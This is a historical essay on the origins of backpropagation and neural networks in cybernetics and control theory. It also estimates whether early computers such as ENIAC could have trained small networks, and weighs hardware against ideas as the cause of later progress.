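A more direct way to find a slope is to change the weight slightly and run the network again. When the weight from A to C rises from 0.5 to 0.501, the loss rises from 1 to about 1.004, so the slope is about 4, as before. Testing all six weights this way takes seven forward passes, one with no change and one for each weight. Backpropagation finds all six slopes with one forward and one backward pass.

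The difference is small for six weights but grows with the network. In a network with a million weights, a forward pass needs about one multiplication per weight. The backward pass needs about two per weight, one to send the slope back through the weight and one to find the weight's own slope.

| Method | Multiplications for one set of slopes |
|---|---|
| Testing each weight separately | about 1,000,000,000,000 |
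| Backpropagation | about 3,000,000 |

If a forward pass took one second, testing each weight separately would take more than eleven days, while backpropagation would take about three seconds. A broadcast signal is no faster than separate tests, since it needs about four trials per weight by the earlier estimate.

Werbos describes an unpublished "jitters" machine of Minsky's that changed selected variables and estimated one slope per cycle. Werbos pointed out that his own method found all the slopes in one cycle, making it more efficient by a factor equal to the number of weights.

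Backpropagation requires the computer to store every unit's output from the forward pass for use in the backward pass. Training also takes many small steps, and the slopes must be recalculated for each one. Minsky still considered the method impractical in a 1991 interview, partly because it typically took 100,000 repetitions.

### Flight paths, rounding errors and Freud

Engineers in the early 1960s had the same problem in another form. They wanted the best way to steer an aircraft or rocket when each action affects everything that happens later. Henry Kelley published a gradient method for flight paths in 1960. Arthur Bryson developed a similar one for processes with many stages, and Stuart Dreyfus derived the method from the chain rule in 1962.

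Suppose a cart starts at rest and someone pushes it at the start of each of three seconds, adding 1 meter per second to its speed each time. The last push carries the cart 1 meter farther by the end of the third second. The second push has one more second to act, so it carries the cart 1 + 1 = 2 meters farther, and the first push carries it 2 + 1 = 3 meters farther. An engineer can work backward in this way, calculating each push's effect from the effect of the next one. If the cart should have ended up a meter short of where it did, the engineer can use these effects to work out how much to change each push.

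A layered network has the same structure, with layers in place of seconds and weights in place of pushes, except that a network has to use the same weights for many examples. Dreyfus (1990) dealt with this difference in *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure* by joining the copies of the network for all the examples into one large network. This gives a standard control problem, which the gradient formulas from the early 1960s solve.

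Seppo Linnainmaa reached the general method while studying how rounding errors build up in a long calculation, in his 1970 master's thesis at the University of Helsinki. To find out how much each small error affects the final result, he computed the slope of the result with respect to every intermediate number, working backward from the result. The thesis was in Finnish and didn't mention neural networks. Yuxi Liu found almost no citations of it before the 2010s.

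Werbos applied the idea to networks around 1971, as a doctoral student at Harvard. He was trying to turn Freud's theory of psychic energy into mathematics, with slopes flowing backward in place of the energy. By his account, his committee first doubted that the method would work, and later called it too simple for a Harvard thesis. The political scientist Karl Deutsch helped by giving him a practical problem, fitting a model of nationalism to historical data. Werbos received his doctorate for this work in 1974. He explicitly proposed using the method for neural networks in a 1982 paper.

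David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, worked it out again that year without knowing about Werbos. He started from the Widrow–Hoff rule for a single layer, extended it to several layers of linear units, and then replaced these with smooth S-shaped units. His colleague Geoffrey Hinton objected that two inner units with identical starting weights would receive identical changes and never learn different things, a problem that random starting weights prevent. Hinton also expected gradient descent to get stuck at poor solutions, where every small step increases the error, and he went back to another kind of network for more than a year.

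When that network disappointed him, Hinton wrote a backpropagation program over a weekend. His test network had eight inputs, three inner units and eight outputs, and it had to turn on the output that matched the input. Three on-off units can form eight patterns, so he expected the inner units to use a different one for each input. The weights looked wrong, and he almost gave up on the method before he checked the error and found that it was zero.

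*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) introduced back-propagation to a wide audience. David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France worked out similar methods at about the same time.

### Is control theory cybernetics?

The control engineers had the backward calculation first, and their work arguably counts as part of cybernetics. Control was half of Wiener's subject, and Kelley's problem of choosing a flight path resembles Wiener's problem of predicting one. Both came out of military research and involved choosing numbers to minimize an error or some other quantity. Werbos had studied decision and control as a minor subject, and in his thesis he described his algorithms as part of "cybernetics". Yuxi Liu thinks control theory "practically compels us to find backpropagation".

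But the mathematics of optimal control came from an older tradition. Its backward equations are a general form of those William Rowan Hamilton used for mechanics in the nineteenth century. Engineers also had their own theory of control before Wiener named cybernetics. Kelley's method plans the whole flight in advance and doesn't correct the aircraft on the way, so it isn't a feedback device. By the 1943 definition, a plane that blindly follows such a plan is closer to the striking snake than to the torpedo. The search for the plan does use feedback, since each attempt corrects the last one, but so does any method of successive approximation.

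The history of the neural-network version is also evidence against its descent from the control work. Rumelhart learned about that work only afterwards. Larry Ho, who wrote a standard textbook on optimal control with Bryson, was on Werbos's committee, but Werbos recalled that Ho was among those who doubted the method. If so, even an expert on the backward equations didn't immediately recognize them in a neural network.

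Optimal control is better described as related to cybernetics than as derived from it. There is a clearer line of influence from Wiener's predictor through the Widrow–Hoff rule to Rumelhart, who inherited the squared error and the practice of reducing it in small steps. Rumelhart had to add the backward pass, which was not in Wiener's work or in Widrow and Hoff's.

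## What later researchers took from cybernetics

Wiener's predictor is an ancestor of Rumelhart's 1986 backpropagation method through the Widrow–Hoff rule. Control researchers in the early 1960s had the idea before Rumelhart but didn't pass it on, so their work is only a forerunner. Evidence of contact, such as a citation, a teacher or a letter, can distinguish an ancestor from a forerunner, but resemblance alone can't. Shared funding is weaker evidence. The US Navy paid for Rosenblatt's perceptron and, as Widrow remembers it, for the MIT computer he worked on as a student, but it also paid for much else.

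### What Rosenblatt acknowledged

In his 1958 article, Rosenblatt wrote that the perceptron rested on a position that Hebb, Hayek, Uttley and Ashby had developed. He reduced it to five assumptions:

1. The wiring involved in learning is largely random at birth and differs from one animal to the next.
2. Activity causes lasting changes in the neurons, so a stimulus can become more or less likely to set off a given response.
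3. With enough exposure, similar stimuli come to set off the same cells, and dissimilar stimuli set off different ones.
4. Reward and punishment can help or hinder these changes.
5. Which stimuli count as similar depends on the system and on the surroundings in which it developed.

Of the four men, only Ashby and Albert Uttley were cyberneticians. Both belonged to the Ratio Club, and Uttley designed learning machines at a British radar laboratory. Hebb worked outside Wiener's circle, and Friedrich Hayek is better known as an economist, though he also wrote a book on perception.

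The perceptron's units came more directly from cybernetics. In his 1962 book, Rosenblatt called his model neuron a "direct descendant" of the one McCulloch and Pitts had proposed. But he complained that designers who used it in logic-based networks had to know exactly what a brain computes before they could start, and that a single wrong connection could stop some of their networks from working. He kept the threshold unit, made much of the wiring random, and used probability in place of logic.

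None of the five assumptions includes a rule for correcting errors. The fourth allows for reward but does not specify what a reward should change or by how much. Rosenblatt took from cybernetics the parts that a learning rule could act on, and he and his colleagues added the rule.

### A course at MIT

In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Bernard Widrow* (2013), Widrow recalls entering MIT in 1947, when Wiener was its most famous professor, and learning Wiener's filter theory there as a graduate student. Yuk Wing Lee, who had studied under Wiener in the late 1920s, did more than anyone to bring that theory into electrical engineering, through his teaching and his research group at MIT.

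In 1956 Widrow spent a week at the Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence. Back at MIT, he spent about six months "thinking about thinking". He guessed that a brain-like machine would take 25 years to build, and as a young professor he would lose his job if he went that long without results. He looked for a smaller project and came up with "a Wiener filter that could adjust itself", which he simulated on an IBM 701 computer.

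The best-documented line from Wiener to present-day training runs through Widrow, but it passed on only part of cybernetics. Widrow took the formula from Wiener and got the wish to make it learn from a workshop that Wiener did not attend. Widrow calls Wiener's *Cybernetics* "a whole hodge-podge of ideas".

### Lerner's laboratory in Moscow

Vapnik joined the laboratory of the cyberneticist Alexander Lerner as a doctoral student. Rodemann and Bailie describe Chervonenkis as Lerner's student too, but he had joined as an engineer a few months before Vapnik. According to *Vladimir N. Vapnik*, a profile on the Institute of Control Sciences' website, the two worked from 1962 to 1971 on the generalized portrait method, a way of recognizing patterns. Gammerman and Vovk (2015) list a 1965 paper on it by Vapnik, Lerner and Chervonenkis in a Soviet journal whose English edition was titled *Engineering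 Cybernetics*.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis's most important result concerns overfitting, which Wiener had met in his tests on recorded flights. Suppose a learner can choose among 1,000 useless rules, each with an even chance of being right on any example. A given rule has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten examples in a row right, so on average about one of the 1,000 will look perfect by luck, and a learner that picks the rule with the fewest errors will choose it. In 1968 Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved under what conditions this danger fades as the number of examples grows, even if there are infinitely many rules.

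The link to Lerner is well established, but how much of Wiener's thinking came through it is less clear. Soviet critics had dismissed cybernetics as a capitalist pseudoscience, but by the early 1960s it was in fashion. The institute let Lerner's group take up pattern recognition partly so that the group would compete with another laboratory. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a logician who left the Soviet Union in 1973 recalls that people there called the whole field "cybernetics". A cybernetics laboratory could therefore do work that owed little to Wiener, and the 1968 theorem belongs to probability theory.

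### Work that did not travel

Copeland and Proudfoot searched the later literature for traces of Turing's 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory. The British researchers who built or simulated nerve-like machines in the 1950s, including Ashby and Uttley, did not mention Turing's networks. The report first appeared in print in 1968, in the collection *Cybernetics: Key Papers*, and again in 1969, but attracted little discussion. Rumelhart and his colleagues did not mention it when they wrote about the history of their field in 1986.

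In 1958 Rosenblatt presented the perceptron at a symposium at the National Physical Laboratory, where Turing had worked. He told the audience that Ashby's homeostat was the only earlier machine that could improve by itself. The cybernetician Stafford Beer replied coldly that everyone there must have heard of Uttley's work, but nobody seems to have mentioned Turing's.

Turing also seems to have taken little from cybernetics. He talked with Wiener in 1947 and had read a 1945 report by von Neumann that briefly mentions McCulloch and Pitts. But when Ashby praised *Cybernetics* to him in a letter, Turing replied that he had not yet read Wiener, according to a summary in Archives Hub, a catalogue of British archives. Turing had written his own report in the summer of 1948, before the book came out that autumn. He met McCulloch in 1949 and, as his friend Robin Gandy remembered, called him a charlatan.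 Copeland and Proudfoot leave open whether the 1943 neuron paper influenced Turing at all.

McCulloch said that Turing's 1936 paper had put him on the right track. In 1945, von Neumann used McCulloch's neurons to describe the logic circuits of the modern computer. According to the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, von Neumann also called the machine's storage its "memory", a word that was as jarring then as "neuron". Every computer that trains a neural network thus descends in part from the 1943 paper, though this line of influence had nothing to do with learning.

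*Investigating AI's Challenges in Reasoning and Explanation from a Historical Perspective* (2023) cites informed people of the time who thought that Wiener's memorandum to Vannevar Bush contained most elements of von Neumann's computer, but not the stored program. They suggested that if Bush had circulated it widely, we might now speak of a "Wiener machine".

### The name "artificial intelligence"

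Much of the influence cybernetics did have is hard to see because the next generation of researchers worked under another name. John McCarthy, a new assistant professor at Dartmouth, introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in his 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop. In a book review some three decades later, he said he had chosen it partly "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought the field's concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted to avoid either accepting Wiener as a guru or having to argue with him.

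McCarthy recalled this long afterward, and elsewhere he gave another, compatible reason. He and Claude Shannon had been editing a book called *Automata Studies*, and he was disappointed that so many contributors sent in papers on abstract machines that had little to do with intelligence. He wanted a title that nobody could misunderstand. He was avoiding Wiener and the word "cybernetics" more than the subject matter, since the proposal listed "neuron nets" as a topic and Marvin Minsky was invited because he had worked on them.

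In the 1960s, Haigh writes, the leaders of AI firmly excluded topics they had inherited from cybernetics. Allen Newell, one of those leaders, later recalled that the split followed university departments, with researchers on continuous systems going to electrical engineering and AI researchers to computer science. His colleague Herbert Simon held that a computer was thinking when it proved a theorem but not when it solved a differential equation numerically. By that standard, neither Wiener's predictor nor a modern neural network, whose training consists entirely of numerical calculation, would count as thinking.

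In 1962 Rosenblatt wrote that the perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model" and that inventing devices for artificial intelligence was not his main concern. He also didn't care much for the label "cybernetics", which he listed with "bionics" and "intelectronics" among recent "linguistic artifacts".

*On a measure of intelligence* quotes the statistician Michael Jordan, who finds it ironic that Wiener's agenda now dominates under McCarthy's term, "artificial intelligence". Jordan includes statistics, pattern recognition, control theory, operations research and information theory in that agenda. This gives Wiener generous credit, because statisticians had their own reasons for fitting models to data and would have continued without him.

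### A quarrel and a loss of money

Cybernetics had also lost its central partnership in 1952, when Wiener broke off contact with McCulloch and Pitts around the time McCulloch moved to MIT to work near him. Wiener's biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman trace the break to an accusation by Wiener's wife about how McCulloch's young colleagues had behaved towards the Wieners' daughter. They consider the accusation false, but they rely heavily on memories from decades later. Wiener had been something of a father to Pitts, who burned his unpublished doctoral work and gradually withdrew from research.

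The quarrel may explain why nobody combined Wiener's statistics with McCulloch and Pitts's networks in the 1950s, when all three were in the same city. It doesn't explain the decline of neural networks well, because that decline came later. McCulloch's group published a celebrated study of the frog's eye in 1959, and the perceptron's best years also came after the break. Haigh reports that a citation analysis by Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières found work on neural networks more prominent than symbolic AI through the 1950s and into the early 1960s, but cited much less often in the 1970s and 1980s.

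That timing fits Cariani's account better, in which supporters of symbolic AI took control of national funding in the mid-1960s and cut off funding for cybernetics. Rosenblatt's Navy contract dates from 1957, well before the shift. The Soviet case also supports this account, since researchers there kept working on learning machines through the 1960s in institutes where cybernetics was in favor. But the funding shifted just as Rosenblatt, Widrow and others were failing to train inner layers, so the sponsors had both technical and political reasons to withdraw.

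### How neural networks came back

Neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s, and they returned largely outside the AI laboratories. Rumelhart was a psychologist. Bell Labs, the research arm of a telephone company, provided the first well-known application by training networks, from the mid-1980s, to read handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. Communications of the ACM reports that until recently people were more likely to call such work machine learning than AI. In 1994, half a century after McCulloch and Pitts, David Brée, who led the AI group at Manchester University, described neural networks as the most recent of AI's few successes.

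Historians disagree about how to tell this history. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, in "Neurons Spike Back" (2018), describe a long contest between machines that learn from data and machines that follow rules. In their account, the learning side begins with cybernetics and makes its comeback with deep learning. Ronald Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015) focuses more on the fate of cybernetics itself. The name took on too many meanings and lost scientific standing, while the vocabulary of "information" spread widely. Buchanan and colleagues complain about a later stage of the same process, in which people take cybernetics to mean little more than feedback control.

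Haigh treats AI largely as a brand that researchers used to win money and position, so whether work counted as AI often depended on its author's department. He also draws on the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, who argues that pattern recognition was a largely separate research community from the start. If so, neural network research declined and revived less dramatically than computer scientists remember, because part of the field had carried on in engineering schools the whole time.

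Mendon-Plasek's point seems to me the most useful for judging influence. Widrow's rule and Vapnik's theory both came out of engineering institutions and survived the years when AI ignored them. "Neurons Spike Back" describes a real contest, but mainly one over the name and the money. Kline's account best explains why so few people who use these methods today would call themselves Wiener's heirs.

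### The loop that dropped out

Even the direct successors of cybernetics had begun to drop its feedback loop between a machine and its environment. Rosenblatt praised Ashby for studying an organism and its environment together, and insisted that a perceptron is "never studied in isolation". His experimental system always included a set of stimuli and a trainer. In his standard experiments, however, the stimuli came in a fixed or random order, so the perceptron's answer had no effect on which stimulus came next. In contrast, the surroundings of Ashby's homeostat had reacted to its actions, and the output of Clark and Farley's net had determined its next input.

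The idea of the feedback loop lasted longer in control engineering, where researchers were using the term "reinforcement learning" by the mid-1960s for systems that adapt their behavior to feedback. In *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) trace this idea through to chatbots. They describe training on human preferences as a control loop in which the model is the system being controlled, people's judgments are the feedback signal, and reinforcement learning is the controller.

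The comparison holds only in part. The signal usually comes from the second network trained on people's rankings, so the people are no longer in the loop. After training, the weights stay fixed until the next version. The loop is more complete when a model works as an agent that acts, reads the result and acts again, although its weights usually don't change while it works.

Retraining is a slower form of feedback, and it can become unstable in the way the 1943 paper described. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues used the term "performative prediction" for forecasts that change what they forecast. For example, a navigation service might publish the expected time to cross a bridge, and a long forecast would send drivers elsewhere. In this example, the service retrains after each round by publishing the last measured time as its new forecast.

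| How drivers respond | Forecasts in successive rounds, in minutes |
|---|---|
| actual time = 60 − 0.5 × forecast | 20, 50, 35, 42.5, 38.8 |
| actual time = 100 − 1.5 × forecast | 42, 37, 44.5, 33.3, 50.1 |

A forecast of 40 minutes would come true in both cases. The service's forecasts approach 40 when drivers respond weakly and swing further away when they respond strongly, even though the first forecast is only two minutes off. Each round multiplies the error by −0.5 in the weak case and −1.5 in the strong case, just as the feedback loop multiplied it by 1 − k. More data on past crossings would not help the service in the second row, because the problem is how it reacts to them.

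Rodemann and Bailie found a similar multiplier in learners that choose or label their own training data. Call it L. If two versions of the data set differ by some amount before a round of training, they differ by at most L times that amount afterwards. Suppose a learner alters 10 of its 1,000 examples in the first round, and choose the scale so that no two possible examples are more than 1 apart. The data can then move by at most 0.01 in that round. After T rounds, the total movement is at most:

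0.01 × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹)

| L | Limit after 10 rounds | Limit after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |

With L below 1, the learner can run forever without getting far from the data it started with, so its results on those data still provide some evidence about new cases. With L at 1.1, the limit on that distance after 50 rounds is useless because it exceeds 1, the largest possible distance between two data sets on this scale. An engineer can check L before training because it depends on the algorithm, not on unknown facts about the data.

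Rodemann and Bailie assume that the world that produces the data stays the same while the learner alters its sample. Perdomo studies the opposite case, in which the predictions alter the world. Ashby's homeostat faced both kinds of change, because its own switches altered its behavior and Ashby reversed its connections while it ran. But it had only four magnets and could try again.

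## Was computing power what was missing?

In November 1946, Ashby was planning the homeostat and Turing was designing the Automatic Computing Engine, or ACE, at the National Physical Laboratory near London. Turing (1946) advised Ashby to do his experiments "on the ACE, instead of building a special machine". A computer can imitate any other machine given suitable instructions, so Ashby would not have to alter the ACE itself. In the same letter, which Greif quotes, Turing wrote that he cared more about modeling the brain on the ACE than about the computer's practical uses.

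Ashby built the homeostat anyway, and waiting for the ACE would have delayed him. He finished in March 1948, three months before the first electronic stored-program computer ran, at Manchester. According to Copeland and Proudfoot's *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, the laboratory's director halted work on a test version of the ACE in 1947, a pilot model ran in 1950, and the full machine followed in 1958. The laboratory also wanted the ACE to do calculations for the whole country, so Ashby would have had to compete for time on it. He still accepted Turing's principle. Archives Hub summarizes a later letter in which he told Turing that the homeostat was finished and that he thought the ACE could imitate it.

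Turing was waiting for a computer too. In his 1948 report, as Copeland and Proudfoot quote it, he hoped that working electronic machines would make his training experiments "more feasible". A stored-program computer was running at Cambridge in 1949, and Manchester received a commercial one in 1951, though by then Turing had turned to biology. That same year, Anthony Oettinger at Cambridge wrote what Copeland and Proudfoot count as the first program capable of learning.

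John McCarthy later judged that researchers had adopted Turing's preference for standard computers over special machines only by about 1960. He thought the change took so long because many people who began working on machine intelligence before the late 1950s didn't really know about computers and programming. McCarthy became interested in the subject in 1949 but didn't base his ideas on computers until he spent the summer of 1955 at an IBM laboratory. If he was right, a lack of programming experience held people back for some years after the first computers were running.

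### Exclusive-or on ENIAC

The US Army paid for ENIAC, an electronic computer that went into service in 1946, to calculate firing tables for guns. Weik (1961) reports in *The ENIAC Story* that it multiplied two ten-digit numbers in 2.6 milliseconds, or about 385 multiplications a second. An addition took 0.2 milliseconds.

Backpropagation did not exist yet, but we can estimate how long ENIAC would have taken to train a small network with it. Exclusive-or needs two inner units and an output unit. Each has two weights for its inputs and a third with a constant input of 1, so the network has nine weights. Let every unit use the common S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The steepness of this curve is the unit's output times one minus the output, which costs one multiplication. One training step on one example then takes 24 multiplications:

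| Part of the step | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Weights times inputs, going forward | 6 |
| Reading the S-shaped curve between table entries | 3 |
| Steepness of the curve at each unit | 3 |
| Output error times steepness and step size | 2 |
| Passing the result back to the two inner units | 4 |
| Change for each weight whose input isn't constant | 6 |

Suppose training takes 25,000 steps, or 6,250 passes through the four cases. This is a guess, but a reasonable one for small steps from random starting weights. Training would then require 600,000 multiplications, which would have taken ENIAC 26 minutes, plus a few minutes for additions. Even with 100,000 steps, the number Minsky considered typical of backpropagation in 1991, ENIAC would have finished in under two hours.

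A person could have done the same calculations more slowly. Weik writes that someone skilled with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to compute a shell's trajectory, which took ENIAC 30 seconds, a ratio of 2,400 to 1. At that rate the 26 minutes become about 1,040 hours, so one person working full-time in 1943 could have trained the network in about half a year.

The experiment didn't depend on backpropagation, because ENIAC could have tested and adjusted one weight at a time. This takes 18 forward passes and about 180 multiplications per example, so the whole training would have lasted a little over three hours. ENIAC was therefore fast enough, but the method only works if the units respond gradually. Someone in 1946 would have had to give up the all-or-none neuron and think of following a slope in small steps.

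ENIAC would have been tiresome to use. Before 1948, operators programmed it by plugging in cables and setting switches, and Weik writes that a new problem meant weeks of checking and set-up. According to the Computer History Museum, one of ENIAC's nearly 18,000 vacuum tubes failed every day or two, though the maintenance team eventually learned to fix a failure in 15 minutes. ENIAC suited the task well in one respect, because it had three "function tables", banks of switches that could each store 104 values of any curve the user chose. One of them could have held the S-shaped curve.

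### Larger networks

The Bell Labs digit reader is a better guide to how much computation a useful network needs. Yann LeCun and his colleagues published a version of it in 1989. Andrej Karpathy, a deep-learning researcher who rebuilt it in 2022, counts 9,760 weights and about 64,000 multiplications for a forward pass on one image. Training involved 167,693 image presentations. If each presentation takes as many multiplications as three forward passes, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass, the total is about 3.2 × 10¹⁰ multiplications.

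Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Roughly half of these were multiplications. Newer models have probably used more operations.

| Network | Multiplications to train | Time on ENIAC |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or, nine weights | 6 × 10⁵ | 26 minutes |
| Digit reader of 1989 | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 2.7 years |
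| Grok 4 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁶ years |

The last of these times is more than a million times the age of the universe. The digit reader's training time is far shorter, at 2.7 years of continuous running. In its last six years ENIAC ran without trouble for about 100 hours a week, and at that pace the training would have taken four and a half years.

ENIAC could not have held the digit reader, however. It stored at most twenty numbers, in units called accumulators, and each multiplication tied up four of them. The nine weights for exclusive-or would have taken nine more, leaving seven for everything else, which is just about enough. A third inner unit would have raised the number of weights to 13. With four accumulators for multiplying and four for the outputs of the network's units, the total would have been 21, one more than ENIAC had. Even if a programmer had packed two five-digit numbers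 into one accumulator, the largest possible network would have had about 25 weights, and the digit reader had nearly 400 times as many.

Memory grew quickly in the 1950s. The Army added a magnetic-core memory for 100 numbers to ENIAC in July 1953. Clark and Farley's nets of 1954 had about 180 weights. In December 1955, *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems* (Weik, 1955) described 84 American systems. One of them, the IBM 704, did roughly 4,000 multiplications a second and could eventually hold 32,768 numbers in core memory. It would have had room for the digit reader's weights and could have done the multiplications in about three months of continuous running.

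So a small useful network was out of reach in the 1940s and barely possible by 1960, for someone who had the method and could monopolize one of the best computers in the world for three months. A researcher could have made only four such runs a year, which left little room for failure. Nothing like a modern language model was possible, because training Grok 4 took nearly 10¹⁶ times as many multiplications as training the digit reader.

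### Data

The digit reader also needed 7,291 labeled images, each a grid of 16 by 16 points. ENIAC took its input from punched cards. At one decimal digit per point, each image would have needed four 80-column cards, and the whole set about 29,000. The machine would have had to read the stack 23 times. Someone would first have had to collect the handwriting, measure the darkness of 1.9 million points and punch the results.

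Faster arithmetic would not have shortened that work. Wiener's predictor had also been short of flight records, and IBM's speech recognizer of the 1970s had been short of text. Language models have large amounts of text to learn from because people have spent decades typing into computers for other purposes. The spread and networking of computers, rather than their speed, eventually solved the data problem.

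### The argument for hardware

Sutton (2019), a reinforcement learning researcher, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods which can use more computation work best in the end. He says researchers tend to assume their computing power won't grow, so they build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first and then stops helping, while the cost of computation keeps falling. His examples include the massive search that beat the world chess champion in 1997, the Go programs that repeated the pattern twenty years later, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

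Some cyberneticians already favored general methods over built-in knowledge, as Sutton later did in "The Bitter Lesson". Ashby wanted a machine whose designer had to know as little as possible, and Turing wanted to teach a machine instead of filling it with knowledge. If general methods need only faster computers to succeed, their designs should have succeeded as computers improved.

Ashby's homeostat is a good test of this, because its random search is as general as a method can be. Suppose such a search used as much computation as Grok 4's training, the largest training run on record, and each trial took only one operation. Each extra two-way switch doubles the average number of trials, and 2⁸⁸ is about 3 × 10²⁶, so the search would find the right positions of only 88 switches. Sutton writes that search and learning seem to scale arbitrarily, but that depends on how much each additional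 unit of computation improves the result. He partly concedes this when he writes that progress came once massive computation was available "and a means was found to put it to good use".

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that the kind of hardware matters as well as the amount. A research idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available computers and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. A good idea that doesn't suit them can look like a failure for decades. Her main example is deep neural networks, which succeeded long after most of their algorithms were invented.

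ENIAC's history illustrates her point. It originally did arithmetic in several places at once, which made it hard to program, so in 1948 its engineers converted it to carry out one instruction at a time. Nearly all later computers worked that way. This design was good for logic and bookkeeping but inefficient for neural networks, which need huge numbers of multiplications that don't depend on each other. Chips that do many of these multiplications at once came from computer graphics. The blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, compares two systems from 2012. DistBelief used tens of thousands of ordinary processor cores, while AlexNet, the image classifier that started the present boom, used two graphics chips.

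A network also has to suit its hardware. When Karpathy moved the 1989 network to a modern graphics chip, it trained more slowly than on his laptop. The network is tiny and learns from one image at a time, so most of the chip went unused.

Hooker's argument applies well to the years between 1986, when backpropagation became widely known, and 2012. It applies less well to the 1940s, because McCulloch, Pitts and Turing had no good training method for faster computers to run.

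### The argument for ideas

Backpropagation shows how much computing an idea can save. For a network with a million weights, testing each weight separately takes about 330,000 times as much computing as one forward and one backward pass. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it takes about eight years to grow by a factor of 330,000. The saving increases with the size of the network, and for a billion weights the equivalent growth in compute would take twelve years.

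The same dashboard gives a reason to doubt that computing power is a separate cause. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar's worth of AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Multiplied together, these give 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in compute. Most of the growth therefore comes from spending more money, which companies do because they have a method that repays it. The Army spent $486,804 on ENIAC because it had a method for computing trajectories and a war that required them. If someone in 1950 had shown that a network could learn to read, computing time for such work might have been easier to get.

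More compute doesn't guarantee a better model either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 used more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet people did not judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some suspect that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements other companies had made. In the same article, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic explains that companies run many smaller experiments before a long training run to check that the algorithm is right.

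That last point also supports the case for hardware, because the experiments use a great deal of computing. One benefit of fast computers is that researchers find out sooner which ideas work. Hinton could try backpropagation over a weekend. Charles Rosen's group in the 1960s tested its schemes by hand on yellow pads, and a bad idea took almost as long to reject as a good one took to confirm.

### A network from 1989 on a laptop

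Karpathy's rebuilt digit reader allows a rough measurement of both effects. LeCun's group trained the original for three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's laptop took about 90 seconds, a speedup of roughly 3,000, without using the laptop's graphics hardware. He then applied methods that researchers had developed since 1989, without making the network any bigger:

| Version | Errors on 2,007 test images |
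|---|---|
| 1989 design | 82 |
| With the type of loss that language models use | 87 |
| And a newer form of gradient descent | 72 |
| And slightly shifted copies of the training images | 43 |
| And dropout, which randomly silences units in training | 32 |
| 1989 design with seven times as much data | 54 |
| All the changes and the extra data | 24 |

The newer ideas removed about 60% of the errors, and extra data alone removed about a third. The original images are lost, so Karpathy shrank images from a later collection of handwritten digits to the old size. That probably explains some of the difference between his starting 82 errors and the 102 that LeCun's group reported. He also chose his changes while watching the errors on the same test images, so the gains are probably slightly overstated.

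The better ideas made training take almost four times as long, which by Karpathy's estimate would have turned three days into almost twelve in 1989. After adding them, he ran out of easy improvements. A small version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did worse than the old network at the same size. Other modern techniques, such as those that keep very deep networks stable, only matter in much larger models. He concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

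A researcher in 1989 could therefore have improved results a good deal with better ideas, but only within the limits of the hardware. Hooker's argument applies here too, since some of the ideas that later mattered most would have looked useless if anyone had tried them then. Karpathy was more struck by how little had changed. In 1989, as in 2022, researchers trained layers of units end to end with backpropagation and stochastic gradient descent. More had changed in the 33 years before 1989, which go back to 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop.

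### How to tell the two explanations apart

Researchers in the 1960s seem to have been held back more by the lack of a good method than by a shortage of machine time. Stafford had an IBM 7090 but couldn't justify his procedure. When Shun-ichi Amari had a gradient method for several layers in the late 1960s, the computers of the day were powerful enough to train a five-layer network on a small problem. By the late 1980s, computing power was what researchers lacked.

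The timing of discoveries is harder to interpret. Werbos, Rumelhart, Parker and LeCun all proposed backpropagation for neural networks within about five years in the 1980s, which suggests a common cause. Cheaper computers are an obvious candidate, but interest in neural networks was also reviving, which would have had the same effect. Kelley, Bryson and Dreyfus had already worked out the backward calculation for flight paths, where it was immediately useful, on the much slower machines of the early 1960s.

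Running a learning method from the 1940s on a modern computer, on a task that people want done, would be more convincing than either kind of history. Ashby's random search doesn't need this experiment, because simple arithmetic already shows that no computer will ever be fast enough.

Wiener's broadcast message is a more interesting case. With a graded signal and the earlier estimate of four trials per weight, the digit reader's 9,760 weights need about 39,000 forward passes for each update, where backpropagation needs the equivalent of three. Training with the same number of updates would therefore take about 13,000 times as long:

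| Computer | Backpropagation | Broadcast signal |
|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, if it had the memory | 2.7 years | 34,000 years |
| The 1989 workstation | 3 days | 107 years |
| Karpathy's laptop | 90 seconds | 2 weeks |

Four trials per weight is probably too few for a layered network, where the effect of one weight depends on the others. Whoever ran the test would also have to choose the size of the changes, which Wiener did not specify, without borrowing too much from later work. But the test would take only two weeks on a laptop. If the network learned to read digits, then Wiener's scheme mainly lacked speed, and it would have needed a machine about a million times faster than ENIAC.
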